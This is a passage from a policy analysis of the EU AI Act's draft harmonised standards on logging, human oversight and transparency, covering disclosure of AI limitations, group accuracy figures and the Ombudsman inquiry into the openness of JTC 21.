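Part 1 relies on three other standards: EN 18286 on quality management, prEN 18228 on risk management and ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. Some or all of their content counts as part of Part 1's requirements. All three were still drafts when the Enquiry on Part 1 opened.

SC 42 leads the international project ISO/IEC 24970, and JTC 21's Working Group 3, on engineering, handles it in Europe. The document describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for recording events. Organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. Its Enquiry closed on 10 February 2026, and Luxembourg still listed it as under development in July. In its February edition, ETUC expected the document to support Article 12 "at least in part" if the Commission's assessment was positive.

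The division between the two logging texts seems sensible. ISO/IEC 24970 covers how AI systems in general should record events, while Part 1 covers which events the Act requires them to record and how long the records must be kept. The transparency draft could use ISO/IEC 12792 in a similar way, but the public information does not show whether it does.

The dependence on risk management is more concerning. Part 1 takes its definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation from prEN 18228, a draft that had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration by December 2025. If JTC 21 changes the definition of harm, the retention rule changes with it. The rule also applies only to identified hazardous situations. A provider that never considered missed cancers in its risk assessment would have no obvious reason to extend the retention period, and the hospital would lose the records that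 could reveal the omission. The contents list includes a subclause on continually reassessing which events to log, which might lead the provider to correct the mistake later. That would not recover logs the hospital had already deleted.

### One set of instructions from three standards

The public contents list for Part 3, on human oversight, shows that some of the transparency material went into that part when the draft was split. One subclause of CEN/CENELEC's draft, on interpreting outputs, covers support and training material for the people who oversee the system. Helping deployers interpret outputs is also the central aim of Article 13. Another subclause covers oversight measures that the deployer has to carry out, including the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and limits on the risk that remains. A provider would look there to find out whether it may simply instruct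 the hospital to have a doctor check every routine scan.

The list also includes functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One group of measures consists of reviews after the event, which will usually require logs.

A provider would therefore have to assemble its instructions from at least three documents: the passage on logs from clause 6.2 of Part 1, the passage on oversight from clause 6.1 of Part 3, and presumably most of the rest from Part 2. The deployer needs the resulting instructions to be consistent. If a doctor is expected to investigate unusual rankings, for example, the instructions should also explain which log entries to look at. Because the parts are drafted and voted on separately, one could change without the others. According to ETUC's December edition,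 JTC 21 has a group that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across its standards.

The split also affects the presumption of conformity, because each part needs its own citation. If the Commission cited Part 2 before Part 1, a provider might benefit from the presumption for most of Article 13 but still have to show by other means that its instructions on logs were adequate.

### Skipping the final vote

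The October 2025 shortcut saves time, but it leaves national bodies with no vote on the changes made in response to their comments. In the calendar it adopted in November 2025, JTC 21 also set strict time limits for resolving comments. Hospitals, employers and other deployers who want clearer instructions should therefore comment during the Enquiry. Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country can do so through the national standards body, although national deadlines may be earlier than the European one.

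The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first of the requested standards to reach Enquiry. It failed when the Enquiry closed in late January 2026, with too little support both in the number of national members in favour and in the vote weighted by population. National bodies submitted 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to them, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for the points still in dispute. By May the logging draft cited the text as "FprEN 18286". The prefix marks a final draft that goes to a formal vote, so the failed Enquiry seems to have prevented the standard from skipping that vote.

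The delay was still modest. Luxembourg listed EN 18286:2026 as published in July, and on 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on a Spanish engineering site. The standard went from a failed Enquiry to legal effect in about nine months.

The transparency standard has less time to recover from a similar setback. JTC 21's Enquiry on another management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lasted 12 weeks. If the Enquiry on Part 2 opens in December 2026 and takes as long, it will close around the time the Commission's request expires, on 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly miss their target of the fourth quarter of 2026. Another nine months after the Enquiry would put the citation at around the end of November 2027, days before Article 13 starts to apply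 to hiring tools and other Annex III systems on 2 December. A positive vote could bring the citation forward by several months. Without a positive vote, many providers will have to write their first instructions from the draft.

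## How much must providers disclose about limitations?

A provider writing instructions from a draft of the standard, or from Article 13 alone, has to decide how much to disclose about its system's weaknesses. It could write one sentence warning that accuracy may vary, or attach forty pages of test results. WG 4's standard could narrow that range, and how far to narrow it is probably the most important choice in the standard for deployers.

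The Commission has given a few public hints about how much detail it expects. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that one of the main problems was the "level of granularity of technical requirements". In its reply, the Commission did not specify which drafts had this problem or whether they were too vague or too detailed.

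The officials used a checklist that the Commission will use again for its final review. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. These criteria are hard to meet together when a legal duty applies only "when appropriate". If WG 4 defines when it is appropriate to report group results, it comes close to interpreting the Act, but if it doesn't, it leaves the choice to each provider. WG 4 might avoid this problem by setting a measurable threshold, such as the number of test subjects above which a provider must report a group's results.

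Consumer, worker and small-business organisations (ANEC, ETUC and Small Business Standards) follow JTC 21's work, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission's reply does not attribute a view on limitations to any of them or to any member of WG 4. The arguments can still be tested against the Act and what deployers have to do.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

The best argument for detailed disclosure is that deployers cannot watch for a failure they do not know about. In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 1,000 job applicants, and each decision counts as correct if experienced recruiters would have made the same one.

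| Applicants | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 850 | 799 | 51 | 94% |
| Smaller group | 150 | 117 | 33 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 916 | 84 | 91.6% |

An employer who knows only that a tool is 91.6% accurate can expect about 84 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, decide whether that is tolerable, and compare the tool with a competing one whose maker measured accuracy the same way.

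A deployer that is given only the overall accuracy cannot tell how the errors are divided between the two groups. Even if it knows the groups' sizes, an overall figure of 91.6% is compatible with any accuracy between 44% and 100% for the smaller group, and between 90% and 100% for the larger one.

This affects human oversight. Suppose the employer has time to reread 150 applications. If it picks them at random, it will come across about 13 of the 84 errors, compared with 33 if it rereads the smaller group's applications.

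Monitoring also becomes harder. If the tool's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 78% to 68%, its overall accuracy would drop only from 91.6% to 90.1%. Two batches of 1,000 applicants could easily differ by that much by chance, so the employer would have no reason to investigate.

If a provider does not disclose group accuracy, a large employer could perhaps measure it. The employer would need recruiters to reassess a good share of all applications, and it would have to know each applicant's group, which data protection law may make difficult. A firm that hires ten people a year would never collect enough cases. Even if an employer did find that the system was less accurate for one group, some applicants would already have lost a job by then.

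Besides accuracy for each group, a useful disclosure would separate the two kinds of error. If the tool made all 33 errors by passing unsuitable people on for interview, the employer has wasted some time, but if it made them all by rejecting suitable people, the employer may face a discrimination case.

### Reasons to disclose less

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for providers to withhold error rates. A competitor could use a hiring tool's error rate in its sales pitch but couldn't rebuild the tool from it. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold details of training data, because the sources and the way a company selected them may be its main advantage over competitors.

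Article 25 of the Act protects trade secrets when a provider hands documentation to a company that is taking over its role. Article 13 contains no such protection, so a provider cannot cite secrecy to leave out an unqualified item. It could still argue that secrecy makes a qualified item inappropriate to disclose.

Confidentiality agreements with customers would not solve the problem, because Annex VIII of the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers of most Annex III systems to upload their instructions to a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. Competitors and anyone who wants to trick the system will be able to read them.

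Disclosing a limitation can create a security risk. If the instructions revealed that a particular hidden phrase in a CV raises an applicant's ranking, applicants would start using it. The employer only needs to know that hidden text can distort rankings and how to detect it, so the phrase can stay in the technical documentation.

Sometimes disclosing a limitation to deployers also helps people exploit it. For example, an exam-monitoring system might miss a phone held below the desk. The invigilator needs to know this, but a student could use the same information to cheat. Withholding it from the invigilator seems worse than disclosing it, because students can discover the weakness by trying. A separate warning sent only to deployers might be better, but the Act does not clearly provide for two versions of the instructions.

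Fear of liability may lead some providers to keep quiet about a weakness, in case a written admission is used in court, and others to warn about everything. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, discourages both. It applies to software, and courts must consider a product's instructions when they judge whether it is defective, so a provider that leaves out a known weakness also risks liability. According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive does not provide compensation for discrimination alone, so it matters more to the maker of a system that sorts chest scans than to the maker of a hiring tool.

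Length is a more serious problem. A recruiter with 200 applications to process will not find a warning on page 63, and Article 13 itself requires the instructions to be concise. But this is an argument about where to put information and need not mean that the provider leaves it out. Different readers could get different amounts of detail:

- The recruiter gets one page, including an instruction to reread every rejected application from the smaller group.
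- The person who monitors the tool gets the table of results by group, with the number of people tested.
- A data specialist, if the employer has one, gets a description of how the provider ran the tests.

Article 13 requires information that is relevant and comprehensible to deployers, but it does not seem to require a single document. A provider might therefore put its worst results in a part that few people open. WG 4 could prevent this by requiring that any limitation that changes what the operator should do appear on the first page. An assessor could then give that page to several recruiters and ask which applications they would reread. The result would depend somewhat on the recruiters, but it would be a better test of "comprehensible" than the assessor's own impression.

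### Performance for particular groups

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover Article 50, on informing the public. Neither explains what Article 13 requires on group performance, foreseeable circumstances or data. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the late standards.

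Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on which it is intended to be used. The provider of the hiring tool should therefore have the 94% and 78% figures on file. The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 affect only whether the provider must share them with the employer.

This weakens the objection about cost, even for small providers, because copying a table into the instructions takes little work once the tests exist. A lighter rule for small companies would also fit poorly with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern the product and not the provider's resources.

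The standard still has to specify which groups to cover, which measure of error to use and how many people a provider must test. Results from small samples are less reliable. An accuracy of 78% measured on 150 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the gap to the larger group's 94% is almost certainly real. With only 15 people, the margin would be about 21 points, and an employer could waste effort on a gap that does not exist or trust a group result that was only good luck.

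A reasonable default would be for providers to report every group result in the technical documentation, along with the number of people tested. Where a provider tested too few people from a group, it could state that it does not know how well the system works for that group. This uncertainty is a limitation, and an employer with many applicants from that group would want to know about it before buying.

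### Foreseeable circumstances and misuse

Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider therefore has to consider how people will actually use its product. For example, an employer who bought the hiring tool for new applicants might well try it on internal promotions. Recital 65 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", which suggests that providers need not imagine every strange or malicious use.

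The Act leaves open how hard a provider has to look. Two makers of similar tools could honestly reach different lists, one after a week of interviews with recruiters and the other after an afternoon in a meeting room. An assessor has no practical way to check whether a provider foresaw everything it should have. It can check whether the provider consulted certain sources, for example:

- its own test failures
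- customer complaints
- published incidents involving similar systems
- trials with people who do the deployer's job

If WG 4 required a minimum search of this kind, it would be much easier to verify what was foreseeable, and providers would have less incentive to avoid looking.

A longer search produces more warnings, which can again make the document too long. The provider could rank the warnings by likelihood and severity and keep the unlikely ones off the first page. The warning against rejecting the lower half of applicants without reading their applications belongs near the top, because the practice is tempting and affects many people.

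The list of limitations will also change. If three employers complain that a hiring tool marks down applicants with career breaks, the provider now knows about the problem, even if no one could have foreseen it. Article 13 sets no deadline for adding it to the instructions. A standard could set one, or at least require the provider to tell existing deployers when the list changes, since deployers are unlikely to reread the instructions unprompted.

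### Training and test data

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the data fairly fully, including, where relevant, the origin, selection and labelling of the training data. Article 13 entitles deployers to much less, and the standard has to specify how much of the fuller description providers should pass on.

For most deployers, the test data probably matters more than the training data, because it determines what the accuracy figure means. In the screening example, 15% of the people tested belonged to the smaller group. Suppose another employer draws half its applicants from that group. If the tool is as accurate for each group as it was in the test, its overall accuracy will be 86%. That is 140 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, compared with the 84 the employer would expect from the advertised 91.6%.

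To spot this, the employer needs to know each group's share of the test population, and which languages, countries, types of job and years the applications came from. It does not need to know which company sold the provider its CVs or how they were filtered. A description of the test population gives the deployer most of what it can use and reveals little that a competitor could copy, so the interests of provider and deployer conflict less over data than one might expect.

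Training data matters to the deployer where testing has gaps. If the provider trained the tool only on applications in German and never tested it on any other language, it should tell an employer in Brussels. Input specifications alone might not reveal this, because a tool can accept a French CV without ranking it well.

### Why outsiders cannot follow the drafting

Outsiders cannot check whether WG 4 has considered any of these options, because CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the organisations taking part. The online platform for JTC 21 shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so even someone with access could not tell from it whether an expert on disclosure works for a company that would have to disclose.

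Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has been trying to change this since late 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission described transparency as a key principle for standards organisations but said that the minutes could not be shared widely with the public because of data protection and copyright. In May 2025 the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which covers risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold them.

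The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to name the clients they represent. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its interim reviews of the drafts.

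The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. Part of its argument concerned *Public.Resource.Org*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that it must refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The reply also makes the Commission's earlier statement that it did not hold the documents look narrower, since five officials in the responsible AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders on the platform.

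The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their conflict-of-interest provisions would exclude companies that provide AI systems and JTC 21 would lose expertise it needs. That is a fair point about engineering, but it is less convincing for a question like how much providers must reveal about their own products. The conflict of interest there is plain, and publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone.

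On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure covers the whole committee, with no breakdown for WG 4. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, the kind of link Corporate Europe Observatory wanted declared.

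The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, did not accept that the 2024 judgment settled the matter. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

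The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The decision also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the summary does not list. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced this as a request to the Commission. The request is not binding, and it does not mean that the complaint succeeded.

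A change in the law might do more to open up drafting. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for the industry group OpenForum Europe. Legislators could use it to make drafting more open, but almost certainly not in time for prEN 18229-2. When that draft goes to Enquiry, the public will be able to read what WG 4 decided about limitations, but not the minutes that might explain why.
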